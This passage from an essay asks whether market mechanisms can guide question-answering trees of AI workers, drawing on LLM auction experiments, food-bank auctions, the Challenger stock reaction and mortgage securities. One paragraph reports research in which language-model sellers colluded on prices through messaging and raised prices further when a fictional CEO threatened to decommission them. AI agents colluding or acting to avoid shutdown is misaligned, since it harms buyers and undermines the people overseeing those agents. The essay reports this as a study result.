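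The agents failed mostly because they were too patient. They usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, which protects as much profit as possible if the trade goes through. GPT-5.4 agents typically waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed. But each round ended after 300 turns, or about 14 for each of the 22 agents at the start, and closing a one-dollar gap a cent at a time takes 100 improvements. Many rounds ended while some agents could still have traded at a profit. Gemini agents were more willing to trade and would accept a gap of about 50 cents.

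Each agent knew its own value exactly, and prices were public, so the agents had all the conditions that helped random traders. A rule against losses prevents bad trades, but it doesn't make anyone agree to a good one. Random traders agree to good trades by accident, because their prices jump around. Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes, so it doesn't show that smarter traders make worse markets. They also think longer rounds or better feedback might lead to convergence.

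Understanding can also save a lot of time by replacing some trial and error. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates repeated double auctions in which neighbours trade electricity, and compares language models with simpler programs that gradually learn which prices are profitable by trying different ones. The language models made more trades and larger gains from early on by reasoning about past auctions. The simpler programs traded poorly for the equivalent of about 40 days before they caught up. When the market changed, the language models adapted without a new learning period.

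It can replace competition as well. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five language-model sellers with costs of $80 in a market with five buyers who valued the good at $100. Sellers who could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices. They traded at an average of $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A message from a fictional chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins had a much clearer effect, raising the average to $96.26.

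This supports Smith's condition about collusion, but the amount of collusion is hard to measure. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, however, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market, so a high price mainly shows that sellers got more of the gain. They also treat repeated one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues found the same small steps in markets where agents couldn't send messages, and caution against treating them as evidence of collusion.

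The collusion result is a warning mainly for people who want to add prices to a question-answering tree, since the nodes in such a tree are supposed to cooperate. Identical copies that easily agree with one another may not compete.

### What would check an answer to a subquestion?

The random traders are the best evidence so far for the first premise of the argument from markets. No trader understands the market or even tries to, yet the allocation is nearly as good as possible. But every trader has a card with the right number on it and can check a trade with one comparison between that number and the price. A node with the subquestion "Is lemma B true?" has no such number to check its answer against.

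For some subquestions, a computer could play this part. If a node writes its proof of lemma B in a formal language, a proof checker can accept or reject every step at once, without the parent understanding any of it. Tests can do something similar for a small piece of code. A tree of limited workers might then get good results by making many attempts and keeping the ones that pass, much as random traders name many prices and only the acceptable ones lead to trades. But a comparable check is hard to imagine for questions like "What approach should we take to this problem?", and splitting a hard problem depends largely on such questions.

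A proof checker also does only part of what a trader's card does. It can confirm that lemma B is true, but not that the larger proof needs it. A trader's card gives the value of a unit regardless of what the other traders do, but the value of lemma B depends on whether lemmas A and C are true and whether the three together are enough for the larger proof. Only the parent can judge that, and asking it to assign lemma B a value in advance brings back the worry about the top node.

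Mistakes also combine differently in a market than in a proof. In the invented market, the three trades that brought in B3 and S3 still achieved 83% of the possible gain, because the total is the sum of the gains from each trade. If a proof needs three lemmas and one is false, the other two may be worth nothing. A tree should do better on a question that asks for many independent facts than on a proof, because such a question is closer to the auction.

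Markets perform worse when traders must commit before they can compare cost and price. Smith ran a pilot experiment in which sellers had to decide at the start of each period whether to produce, and they lost the full cost if they then failed to sell. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in his other markets, and the set of producers did not settle down until the fourth of five periods. Shachat and Zhang (2012), in *The Hayek hypothesis and long run competitive equilibrium*, also found slower and less robust convergence when traders had to make long-run investment decisions. Traders showed very limited rationality in those decisions, but efficiency still became high because they made them repeatedly.

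Most nodes are like these producers in that they must spend their fifteen minutes before anyone can tell whether the answer was worth having. The producers could make up for finding out late by applying what they had learned in the next period, but a node in a basic tree has only one period.

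## Food banks that bid for donated food

Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, collects surplus food from manufacturers and shops and passes it on to about 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Unlike a trader in a laboratory auction, who reads the value of a unit off a card, a food bank manager has to work out what a truckload of cereal is worth from what is already in the warehouse, which nobody at head office can see. Until 2005, Feeding America decided which food bank got what. Since then, food banks have bid for the food in a market the charity created. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the market, describes both systems in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

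Everyone involved had roughly the same goal, to feed people who couldn't afford enough food, so the case is a better guide to a group of cooperative workers than most markets are.

### A truckload of pickles

Under the old system, a food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had already been offered relative to its Goal Factor, a measure of need that mostly reflects the number of poor people in its area. When a donor had a load, Feeding America called the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse and had to pay for transport. A refused load usually counted against the food bank as if it had accepted it. Donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly, and this penalty discouraged refusals.

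In the early 2000s, when Susannah Morgan ran the Food Bank of Alaska, Feeding America offered her a truckload of pickles in five-gallon buckets. According to Sutton (2025) in *How to actually feed America*, she could pay $5,000 to ship pickles she didn't want, or refuse them and lose her place in the queue. Another time, after she had asked for frozen chicken for months, Feeding America found her some in Alabama. If a food bank refused a load, Feeding America called the next one in the queue. According to Sam Altmann in *Choice by Design*, the load went back to the donor after about ten food banks had refused it.

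The queue allocated food by need, as its designers intended. From 2002 to 2004, a food bank with 1% more measured need received about 1% more food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received, and it knew little about the rest. This was Hayek's problem of local knowledge. Head office didn't have the managers' knowledge of which fridges were full, so it kept offering potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast thinks that, with so little information, giving every food bank a similar mix was probably close to the best that Feeding America could do.

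The Choice System, which replaced the queue in July 2005, would handle the same pickles differently. The rules below come from Prendergast's 2016 working paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, and the bids are invented. The pickles appear on a website with the day's other loads, and each food bank can enter a sealed bid in shares, a currency that can only buy food in these auctions. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Morgan doesn't want pickles, so she doesn't bid, and this time she loses nothing by declining.

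Suppose nobody else bids either. On the second day, the rules allow negative bids, down to −2,000 shares. A food bank near the pickle factory bids −500 and one further away bids −1,200. The nearer one wins, because −500 is the higher bid, and receives 500 shares for taking the pickles. If the day's other loads sell for 60,500 shares, the food banks have spent a net 60,000 shares. At midnight Feeding America gives these shares back to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If Alaska has 0.4% of the total, it gets 240 shares, which Morgan can save for a load of apples from Seattle.

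### Budgets, credit and safeguards

Feeding America could have charged real money, but then the food banks that were best at raising money would have got the best food, and those food banks are often not in the poorest areas. If it had charged nothing, every food bank could have asked for every load, and Feeding America would have learned very little from the requests. Shares let it set budgets by need while still making each food bank give up one thing to get another.

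Returning the spent shares each night keeps the total roughly constant, so past prices are a good guide to what a load will cost. If the amount of food rises by 5% in a year, Feeding America increases the number of shares by 5%. Shares don't expire or earn interest, but a food bank that has saved 200,000 stops receiving more.

Several rules protect small food banks, which feared that a market would favour large ones. Sealed bids stop a large food bank from assigning someone to watch the screen and outbid everyone at the last second. Small food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload. Those with below-median Goal Factors can borrow shares without interest, but must put at least half of the shares they receive each night toward repayment. Suppose a small food bank has 4,000 shares, receives 300 a night, and wants a load of cereal that costs 10,000. It can borrow the other 6,000 and repay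 them in 40 nights at 150 a night.

Food banks can also sell their own surplus in the auctions. Under the original rules, sellers gave up 10% of the proceeds, because the committee that designed the system assumed that a food bank with food to sell probably had plenty. Produce could not have a negative price. There was so much of it that, with negative prices, the food banks might have earned more shares than they spent on some days, and Feeding America would have had to take shares away at midnight.

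The auctions still run twice each weekday, according to Feeding America (2024). In Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025), a manager in Missouri wins a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares but loses a truck of baby formula, which goes to a New York food bank for 40,000 shares, more than he has in his account.

### What food banks bought

Food banks valued some foods over others by much more than the designers had expected. Sutton reports that the designers guessed cereal would be worth about 6 times as much as broccoli, but in the auctions it was closer to 35 times. Across 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011, Prendergast found that a pound of cereal cost the same as 49 pounds of produce. A regression in his working paper gives 143 pounds, partly because it compares the logarithms of prices, which gives less weight to the occasional expensive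 load of produce.

These ratios depend on how much food the food banks already have and how many of them bid, so they don't show that cereal feeds people 49 times as well. Many food banks already received more produce than they could use, so another pound was worth almost nothing to them. A price can also be low because few food banks bid on the load. A food bank that badly needs vegetables may bid very little for a nearby load because it expects no competition.

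Food banks used the auctions to specialise. Prendergast divided food into cheap and expensive kinds, and grouped food banks by which kind they bought more of than average. The table gives millions of pounds of food a year for a typical food bank, assuming both groups spend their shares at the same rate.

| | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Average, and the expected share under the old queue | 1.91 | 0.573 |
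| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.685 |
| Food banks that favoured cheap food | 2.30 | 0.514 |

The food banks that favoured expensive food gave up about 760,000 pounds of cheap food for 112,000 pounds of expensive food, nearly seven pounds for one. They usually had good local donors and enough staples already. They also left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. After Prendergast allowed for this, the other food banks had 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the queue.

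Over two-month periods, the groups differed even more. Food banks that favoured cheap food in a given period bought 94% more of it than average, compared with 20% over the long run. Prendergast concludes that much of the market's value comes from correcting temporary imbalances, such as a week when local donors have already sent plenty of eggs. Some of the gap is probably due to luck, because he sorted food banks by what they had won. A food bank that happened to lose two cereal auctions would look as if it preferred cheap food. He chose periods as long as two months to limit this effect.

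The working paper suggests that Feeding America could not have got the same result with a better formula. Much of the specialisation was permanent, but Goal Factor explained only about a third of it, and Feeding America had little other information to put into a formula.

The market also weakened the link between measured need and pounds of food. Under the queue, a food bank with 10% more need got about 10% more pounds, but under the market it got only 4.3% more. Large food banks were buying better food or saving their shares, which left more cheap food for small ones. Prendergast counts this as a success, but anyone who thinks every poor person should get the same number of pounds could call it a failure. John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, had told him at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Arnold later became one of the market's keenest users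 and mostly bought cheap food.

### How large was the gain?

Donations rose after the change. The working paper reports an increase from about 220 million pounds a year to nearly 350 million, and the final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) reports one of over 100 million. Food banks' sales of their own surplus account for only about 12 million. The market gave donors a reason to offer more, because 200 food banks could now bid for a load on the same day and one of them would usually collect it soon.

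However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and no group of food banks stayed on the old queue to show what would have happened without the auctions. Donations rose by 50 million pounds in the first seven months, but Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans eight weeks after the auctions began, and a disaster can bring in a lot of donated food. Katrina is much less likely to explain an increase that lasted for years, but Feeding America may also have become better at finding donors.

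The 2022 paper estimates that moving food to where it was more useful raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. The working paper's estimate of 1.5% to 5.5% is a percentage of all the food that food banks receive from any source. It is equivalent to 45 to 170 million extra pounds, or roughly 17% to 63% of the 270 million pounds that passed through the auctions. The 2022 paper's 21% is near the bottom of that range.

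Altmann used a different method and later data, covering 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, including the losing bids. He had no records of what was in the warehouses, so he inferred it from the bidding. After a food bank wins a load of one type of food, it is about 35% less likely to bid on that type over the following days, and it bids again once it has handed the food out. He used many such patterns to estimate what each food bank needed and how much it could store, then simulated how the same food banks would have done under the old queue. The market's advantage over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food, and about 88% of food banks were better off with the market.

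To find out where this gain came from, Altmann also simulated auctions that sold one load at a time. Replacing the queue with these auctions, which let food banks show how much they wanted a load, produced 36% of the gain. Offering many loads at once produced another 48%, because food banks no longer had to decide about one load without knowing what else was available. Seeing more options before choosing therefore helped most, although these simulations don't show how well a list of loads would work without bidding.

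Altmann's result depends on a model that assumes supply doesn't respond to the allocation system, so it leaves out any extra donations. The model also assumes that clients can always use more of any food, so that only storage limits what a food bank wants. He had to simulate the queue because it had closed nine years before his data began. Both economists measure value by what food banks choose, and neither followed the food to the people who ate it. Still, using quite different methods, they estimated the gain at between a fifth and a third. Both estimates would need large errors for the true effect to be a loss.

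### Would a shared goal make prices unnecessary?

The food banks bear on an argument between John Wentworth and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment. Wei Dai had studied economic theories of why large firms exist and why monopolies do harm. All of them seemed to depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, he argued, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear. This would help HCH, because its copies could share a goal, as Rohin Shah also stressed.

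Wentworth had read some of the same literature but still thought that people with a single goal would need the information in prices. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was trying to grab credit, but they had plenty of coordination problems.

Ben Pace, who lived in the house that charged its members a dollar per microcovid, took Wentworth's side. The housemates set the charge by putting a value on each person's life, multiplying it by the expected loss from an infection, dividing by a million and adding up the results. Each of them could therefore use one number to work out what a risk would cost the whole house. Pace and his colleagues also name prices for favours at work, such as staying late for a meeting or moving to another desk. Sometimes a colleague asks for far more than Pace expected, because the favour has a drawback he didn't know about.

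Wei Dai agreed that prices save people work, but replied that this may not matter much in HCH, because in theory the tree has unlimited free labour for working out what something would cost somebody else. Differing interests seemed to him a different kind of problem, since they give people a reason to misstate their costs. He wasn't very confident about this and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons too. He complained that Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and free labour together would not be enough.

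Food banks come fairly close to sharing a goal. Altmann thinks it highly unlikely that their managers would secretly agree to keep bids low, partly because most of them are "extremely prosocial". Yet Idaho kept getting offers of potatoes, because head office didn't know what was in the warehouse. This supports Wentworth, since the problem didn't require anyone to be selfish.

Managers' differing interests also caused some of the waste, since each manager was responsible for one area's clients. In Altmann's simulation of the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load as they were in the market, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. Managers who cared equally about every client in the country would have turned down more of those loads to leave them for others. Part of the 32.7% gain therefore probably came from better incentives, but Altmann's breakdown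 doesn't separate that from the effect of better information.

Suppose that all the managers share one goal and that labour is free. With 210 food banks and 50 loads a day, a tree could divide the problem into 10,500 separate questions of the form "How much good would this load do at this food bank today?" Free labour helps with the thinking, but somebody still has to look in a fridge in Anchorage to find out whether it is full. Wei Dai's reply is therefore stronger for a question like 351 × 5019, where the tree starts with all the facts, than for food banks.

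A parent node can do little with one answer of "quite useful" and another of "very useful", even if somebody has checked the stock in every fridge. If each node instead reports how many pounds of cereal its food bank would give up for the load, the parent can pick the highest number, which is more or less an auction. Nisan and Segal's proof about honest participants would lead us to expect this. Free labour could replace the managers who work out the bids, but the tree would still need something very like the bids.

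A food bank also needs experience to work out an honest bid. How much cereal it should give up for a load of rice depends on how often each turns up and how badly the other food banks want them. Managers can learn this from past prices. Nodes in a basic tree have no earlier rounds to look up, so they would have to estimate everyone's needs.

### Understanding the rules

The designers understood the rules and why those rules should lead to a good result, but nobody could have said on a given morning where all the food should go. The designers could not guess the value of cereal to within a factor of five.

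To reach that understanding, the committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and Chicago academics met for over a year. Prendergast admits that none of the academics understood the many practical problems that could have ruined the system, so they relied on the directors and staff for that knowledge. He had argued for an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because it gives people less reason to bid strategically, but the others preferred the simpler rule that winners pay what they bid. Food banks practised on a trial version for three months before the real auctions began, and they voted on the whole proposal.

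The designers misjudged which safeguards food banks would need. They set up a committee to hear appeals from food banks that thought their budgets were unfair, but it had not met by 2011. They also let food banks hand over their bidding to Feeding America's staff, but directors did this only when they went on holiday. Food banks used credit for only 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months, but for about 11% from 2008.

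Feeding America has revised the rules since then. Around 2015 it took produce out of the auctions and began sending it straight to one or two city food banks that had been buying almost all of it. Head office had learned from a decade of bidding where the produce was wanted, so it could go back to assigning this one kind of food itself. According to Sutton, Feeding America is now considering replacing the auctions with posted prices, as in a supermarket, because prices have become predictable. That would be quicker, but if demand suddenly jumped, the food might go to whichever food bank clicked first.

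According to the argument from markets, work can be divided without understanding at the top. The food banks' market allocates food this way, but writing its rules did take understanding. Somebody had to decide what counts as need, what counts as a load, and what happens to a truck of pickles that nobody wants. Supporters of question-answering trees can fairly reply that they hope for the same arrangement, in which the designers understand how the tree works but no one understands the whole answer.

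Prendergast thinks two of the food banks' advantages were essential to a market with its own currency. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction can save its shares and try again soon. Food banks also last for decades, so their managers have reason to save. These conditions also helped the designers, who could spend a year on rules for tens of thousands of auctions and could fix whatever went wrong. By contrast, a top node with an unfamiliar question has to choose a way to split it and might use that split only once.

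## The Challenger accident and mortgage securities: when prices gather knowledge and when they do not

A food bank's bid for cereal shows how much that food bank wants it, and nobody else can say the bid is wrong. Some people think markets can also settle a question of fact that no single trader could answer. That would be harder, and much closer to what a question-answering tree has to do. The usual example is the stock market's reaction to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The American market in mortgage securities before 2008 is probably the best counterexample.

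### Four contractors and one faulty part

Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m., New York time, on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had worked on the shuttle. Rockwell International made the shuttle itself and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets. Newspapers reported the next day that nobody knew the cause. In June, after more than four months of work, a presidential commission under William Rogers concluded that seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed.

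Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the four companies' shares through the day. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Five minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in Thiokol because there were far more sellers than buyers, while the other three shares kept trading. The table, calculated from their prices, shows the change since 11:30 a.m., except for the last row, which shows the change over the whole day.

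| | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | no trading | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
| 12:36 p.m. | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| 1:00 p.m. | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Whole day | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

Thiokol's shares fell by more than six times their typical daily movement, while the other companies' shares each fell by less than twice theirs. Investors traded about 1.7 million Thiokol shares, compared with 100,000 on an average day. *The space shuttle and the stock market* (Sutter, 2016), an opinion piece, concludes that the exchange "quickly and accurately identified the responsible party".

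How quickly the market singled out Thiokol depends on whether we look at trading or prices. Maloney and Mulherin think traders had picked out Thiokol within minutes, because buyers were still willing to trade the other three shares when Thiokol's market dried up. The difference took longer to appear in prices. When Thiokol's shares first traded again, at 12:36, Martin Marietta had lost more. At 1:00 Thiokol had lost only slightly more than Martin Marietta, and the gap became large during the afternoon. The next morning, the *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made.

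### Who brought the information?

A few people already knew about the problem with the seals. NASA had been concerned about them since at least 1982, and on the morning of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold. So Maloney and Mulherin searched for trades by people with inside knowledge. Thiokol's insiders reported no trades that day, and the nearest sale was 5,000 shares four weeks later. But the law didn't require engineers and junior managers to report their trades, so the search could easily have missed the people who knew most.

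They also estimated how much anyone could have gained from knowing the answer. If every share of Thiokol sold between the explosion and the halt came from an informed seller, those sellers together avoided losses of about $114,000. Someone who bought the other three shares as they fell and sold them at the end of the day would have made about $24,000 on an investment of $4.5 million. This 0.5% return was lower than the Dow Jones index's 1.1% gain that day.

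Maloney and Mulherin could not find out how the information reached the price. Traders on the exchange floor might have recognised who was selling, or telephoned rocket engineers. The halt was also a public clue, because anyone could see which of the four shares had stopped trading. The research therefore gives good evidence about where prices ended up, but very little about how knowledge in Utah reached New York within a few hours.

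That knowledge also had no visible effect on Thiokol's shares before the accident. They had not traded unusually on the days of earlier launches and were slightly up on the morning of Challenger's, so NASA's managers would have found no warning in the price.

### Does hindsight help the market's case?

We can't tell from one famous success how often markets get such questions right. A random guess among four companies is right a quarter of the time, and people probably wouldn't retell this story if Rockwell's shares had fallen most. However, Maloney had found similar reactions to airline crashes in earlier work.

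Thiokol also had more to lose from any delay to the shuttle, whoever was at fault. NASA accounted for 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that a delay alone would explain a fall of about 4.5%, which leaves about 7 percentage points unexplained. Frederick, Blose and colleagues (1996) found in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* that NASA contractors' shares did significantly worse than expected on average that day, so some of the shock was probably common to all of them.

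A sceptical blog post, Information Transfer Economics' *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), argues that a common shock explains everything. It simulates four share prices that receive the same shock and then move at random, and finds the real prices consistent with this. The extra 7 points were about four times Thiokol's typical daily movement, so chance would be a poor explanation on an ordinary day, but it is more plausible on a day when all four shares were moving far more than usual. Thiokol's shares stayed down for the next two months, but a gap that opens by chance can last just as long.

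The size of the fall is also less impressive than it first looks, because its close match with Thiokol's later costs depends on an assumed profit rate. Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value. Maloney and Mulherin put its later costs at $207 million, made up of $7 million for the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in lost profit on repairs and $150 million in lost profit on a contract that Thiokol stopped bidding for in 1988. The two largest items assume a profit rate of 10%. At 5%, the total would be about $112 million.

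The market was also only days ahead of the newspapers. By 3 February, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that NASA was narrowing the cause to a booster, and on 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the seals lost their resilience in the cold. Analysts at several brokerages thought Thiokol's shares had fallen too far, one of them as late as the end of May. Maloney and Mulherin found only one newspaper that reported how differently the four shares had moved, so few people at the time seem to have taken the prices to show which company was responsible.

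The evidence still favours the view that traders had learned something about Thiokol by the end of the day. But their question was much easier than the commission's. Each of the four suspect companies had its own shares, so the problem was already divided into four parts. If one company had made both the boosters and the fuel tank, no share price could have shown which was at fault. Engineers who wanted to fly the shuttle again needed to know how cold affected the seals, which they could not learn from Thiokol's share price.

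### Traders with different clues

Nobody knows which traders had which clues about Challenger, but in a laboratory the experimenter hands out the clues and can check whether prices combine them. Plott and Sunder (1988) ran three series of such experiments in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. In theory, prices in all three should have revealed what the traders collectively knew.

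An invented example shows how this could happen. The outcome is X, Y or Z, each equally likely beforehand. The true outcome is X, so the experimenter tells half the traders that it isn't Y and the other half that it isn't Z. No trader knows the answer, but the two clues together reveal it.

Suppose traders can buy and sell tickets for three outcomes, X, Y and Z, and each ticket pays a dollar if its outcome is the true one. Traders who know it isn't Y will sell the Y ticket at any price above zero, and those who know it isn't Z will do the same with the Z ticket. As both prices fall towards zero, everyone can see that only X is left, and its price rises towards a dollar. Each trader needs only one clue and the three prices. The coin-tossers in Segal's example could not do this, because neither coin ruled out any outcome until somebody compared the two.

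Now suppose there is only one security, which pays $1 if the outcome is X, $3 if it is Y and $5 if it is Z. The outcome is X, so the security is worth $1, but traders who know it isn't Y expect $3 on average, and those who know it isn't Z expect $2. A trader who knows it isn't Y can still work out the outcome from how the others trade. If it were Z, the other half would know that it wasn't X and would value the security at $4, so if they are keen to sell at $2.50, the outcome must be X.

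But this inference works only if all traders receive the same payments for the same outcome. Otherwise, a keen seller may have a different payment schedule rather than a different clue. Plott and Sunder found roughly this pattern. Prices combined the clues well when traders had a full set of tickets, or when they had one security and identical preferences. When traders had one security and different preferences, prices combined hardly any of the information.

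Later work makes even the successes look less secure. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment under the original conditions and failed to get the same result. When they combined features from different parts of the original design, they did find robust evidence that prices brought traders' information together, but they call the effect fragile and expect it only in limited circumstances. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) read the wider laboratory evidence more favourably, noting that prices can reveal the truth even when each trader's information is imprecise, although how well they do so may depend on the conditions.

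### Why would anyone pay to find out?

Plott and Sunder gave their traders clues for free. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to read the engineering reports, and will want to earn something from doing so. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that this creates a paradox in which the market could never settle. If prices reflected everything anyone could discover, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect nothing, and the first person to do some could make a profit.

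Their solution is that prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as selling shares to buy a house. When a price falls, uninformed traders can't tell whether somebody has learned bad news or just needs cash. This noise lets informed traders buy and sell before the price reveals everything they know. As more people become informed, the price reveals more and research earns less, until paying for research is no better than going without it.

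In their model, a security's return has one part that research can reveal and another that nobody can predict. The share of the first part's variation that the price reflects is

1 − (e<sup>2ac</sup> − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of research, a is how much traders dislike risk, and n compares how much the two parts of the return vary. If they vary equally, n is 1. In that case, when ac is 0.05, the price reflects about 89% of what research can reveal. If research costs four times as much, this falls to 51%, and once ac is above about 0.35, nobody does research.

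The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before.

Maloney and Mulherin think the Challenger case fits this theory, because people who traded with buyers and sellers of the other three shares seem to have earned a modest profit. The same reasoning makes it less surprising that traders hadn't studied the seals before the launch, since research on one part of one product would have been expensive and would have paid only if that part failed.

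The paradox doesn't apply to a basic question-answering tree, because a parent can assign research to a node whether or not anyone profits from it. This is an advantage over a market, but the parent has to judge how much research a question deserves, while traders decide that from what they expect to earn.

### When mortgages default together

Buyers of American mortgage securities in the 2000s would have benefited greatly from research. A bank makes these securities by pooling many home loans and selling bonds that pay out from the borrowers' repayments. The lowest-rated bonds take the first losses, so the highest-rated ones lose money only if many borrowers default.

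Suppose a pool has ten loans, and there is a 90% chance that house prices will rise. Each loan has a 5% chance of default if prices rise and a 30% chance if they fall, so its overall chance of default is 7.5%. The middle bond loses money if at least three loans default, and the top bond if at least five do.

Banks often bought lower-rated bonds from many pools and divided them up again to make a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Suppose a CDO contains the middle bonds from ten of our pools, and its top bond loses money if at least five of those bonds do. Each middle bond has about a 7.2% chance of a loss. The table shows the risk to the two kinds of top bond.

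| Chance of a loss | If failures were independent | With the link through house prices | If house prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bond from one pool | 0.04% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Top bond from the CDO | 0.04% | 8.6% | 86% |

The CDO holds only middle bonds, and they come from ten pools that all depend on house prices. If house prices fall, about 62% of the middle bonds lose money. An analyst who assumed that failures were independent would overlook this shared risk and think both top bonds equally safe.

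Something similar happened to the real bonds. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA bonds (those with the highest rating) that private issuers created directly from mortgage pools in 2006. They lost money on about 90% of the AAA bonds from CDOs made out of such securities.

Analysts who studied mortgage pools modelled each loan, so they could ask what would happen to all the borrowers if house prices fell. The CDO analysts instead looked at how closely their bonds had moved together in the past. Their data covered no nationwide fall in house prices, so the link between the bonds looked weak.

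The two groups sometimes worked for the same bank. Mortgage analysts at UBS wrote in published reports that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower-rated bonds, while UBS was issuing and buying CDOs made from similar bonds. Foote and colleagues don't know why the analysts didn't warn the people working on CDOs, but suspect that the analysts had no reason to speak up or that nobody listened. The case is an expensive example of what can go wrong when people divide a problem and nobody checks whether their answers fit together.

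### Too few prices or too much optimism?

Gorton (2008) emphasises in *The Subprime Panic* that for years the risk in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, had no common price. Banks sold bonds backed by these mortgages in private deals, and only the buyer and seller saw the price. People who thought the bonds were overpriced also had no easy way to bet against them.

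Without such bets, a price can depend entirely on the optimists. Suppose ten investors value a bond at 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100, and each can buy one. If only three bonds exist, the three most optimistic investors buy them at a price between 85 and 90, and the other seven have no effect. If each investor can also sell a bond short (sell a borrowed one, hoping to buy it back for less), the pessimists add to the supply and the price falls to 70.

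In January 2006, a group of banks introduced the ABX, a set of indices based on subprime bonds. Each index covered 20 bonds with the same rating and worked like insurance. A pessimist made regular payments and received compensation if the bonds lost money. For the first time, anyone in the market could see a price for subprime risk and bet on it in either direction.

The first index of subprime bonds started at 100. An index of low-rated bonds launched in early 2007 plunged almost immediately, and the next one opened below 60. In Gorton's account, investors now knew that subprime bonds were in trouble and knew everyone else knew it too. But the indices didn't show who owned the bad bonds. Investors even pulled their money out of funds with only about 2% of their assets in subprime and home-equity loans, because they couldn't check what the funds held.

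Gorton calls part of this account conjecture, and he isn't sure whether the new bets helped end the housing boom or only revealed that it was ending. Francis Longstaff found that during the crisis, changes in the ABX indices predicted changes in share prices and bond yields up to three weeks later. This suggests the indices contained information that other markets hadn't absorbed, even though panicked demand for insurance also pushed them down.

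Foote and colleagues blame beliefs instead. They argue that investors had plenty of information and understood what would happen if house prices fell. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published forecasts for a pool of subprime loans, with losses of 11.1% if house prices stayed flat and 17.1% if prices fell by 5% a year, which they called a "meltdown". House prices later fell further than that, and the forecast loss for a similar group of loans was about 22%, so the Lehman analysts had understood the danger quite well.

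But they gave the meltdown only a 5% chance, flat prices 15%, and continued growth 80%, although house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. The people who sold the securities seem to have believed these forecasts too. Several of the banks that lost most had made subprime loans themselves, and executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of the bank's funds that collapsed.

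Some of the investors who profited most were outsiders using public information. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, bet against subprime bonds after his colleague Paolo Pellegrini calculated that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-run trend. His fund made $15 billion. Michael Burry, a doctor turned investor, made nearly $1 billion after reading the documents that described the loans. Profits of this size are strong evidence that something important was missing from prices.

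The two accounts disagree most directly about CDOs. Gorton says that investors could not, in practice, trace a CDO's value back to the original loans. Foote and colleagues reply that investors could buy detailed loan data and software that did the calculation. Gorton's own figures show that UBS traced the contents of 420 CDOs, which together contained about 4,000 mortgage deals, though only in December 2007. So tracing was possible for a large bank but probably too expensive for many investors. Based on Grossman and Stiglitz's model, we would expect little tracing when research costs so much.

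Foote and colleagues have the better case on what caused the boom. The first ABX index gave pessimists a visible price and a way to bet, yet it stayed close to 100 for most of 2006. Gorton's account is more convincing about 2007, when people stopped lending to institutions whose losses they couldn't see. But widespread optimism among professionals doesn't mean everybody made a fair bet. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that ordinary home buyers had no chance of being the best-informed people in the market, and that regulators were still at fault for letting them borrow so much.

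### Bubbles without secrets

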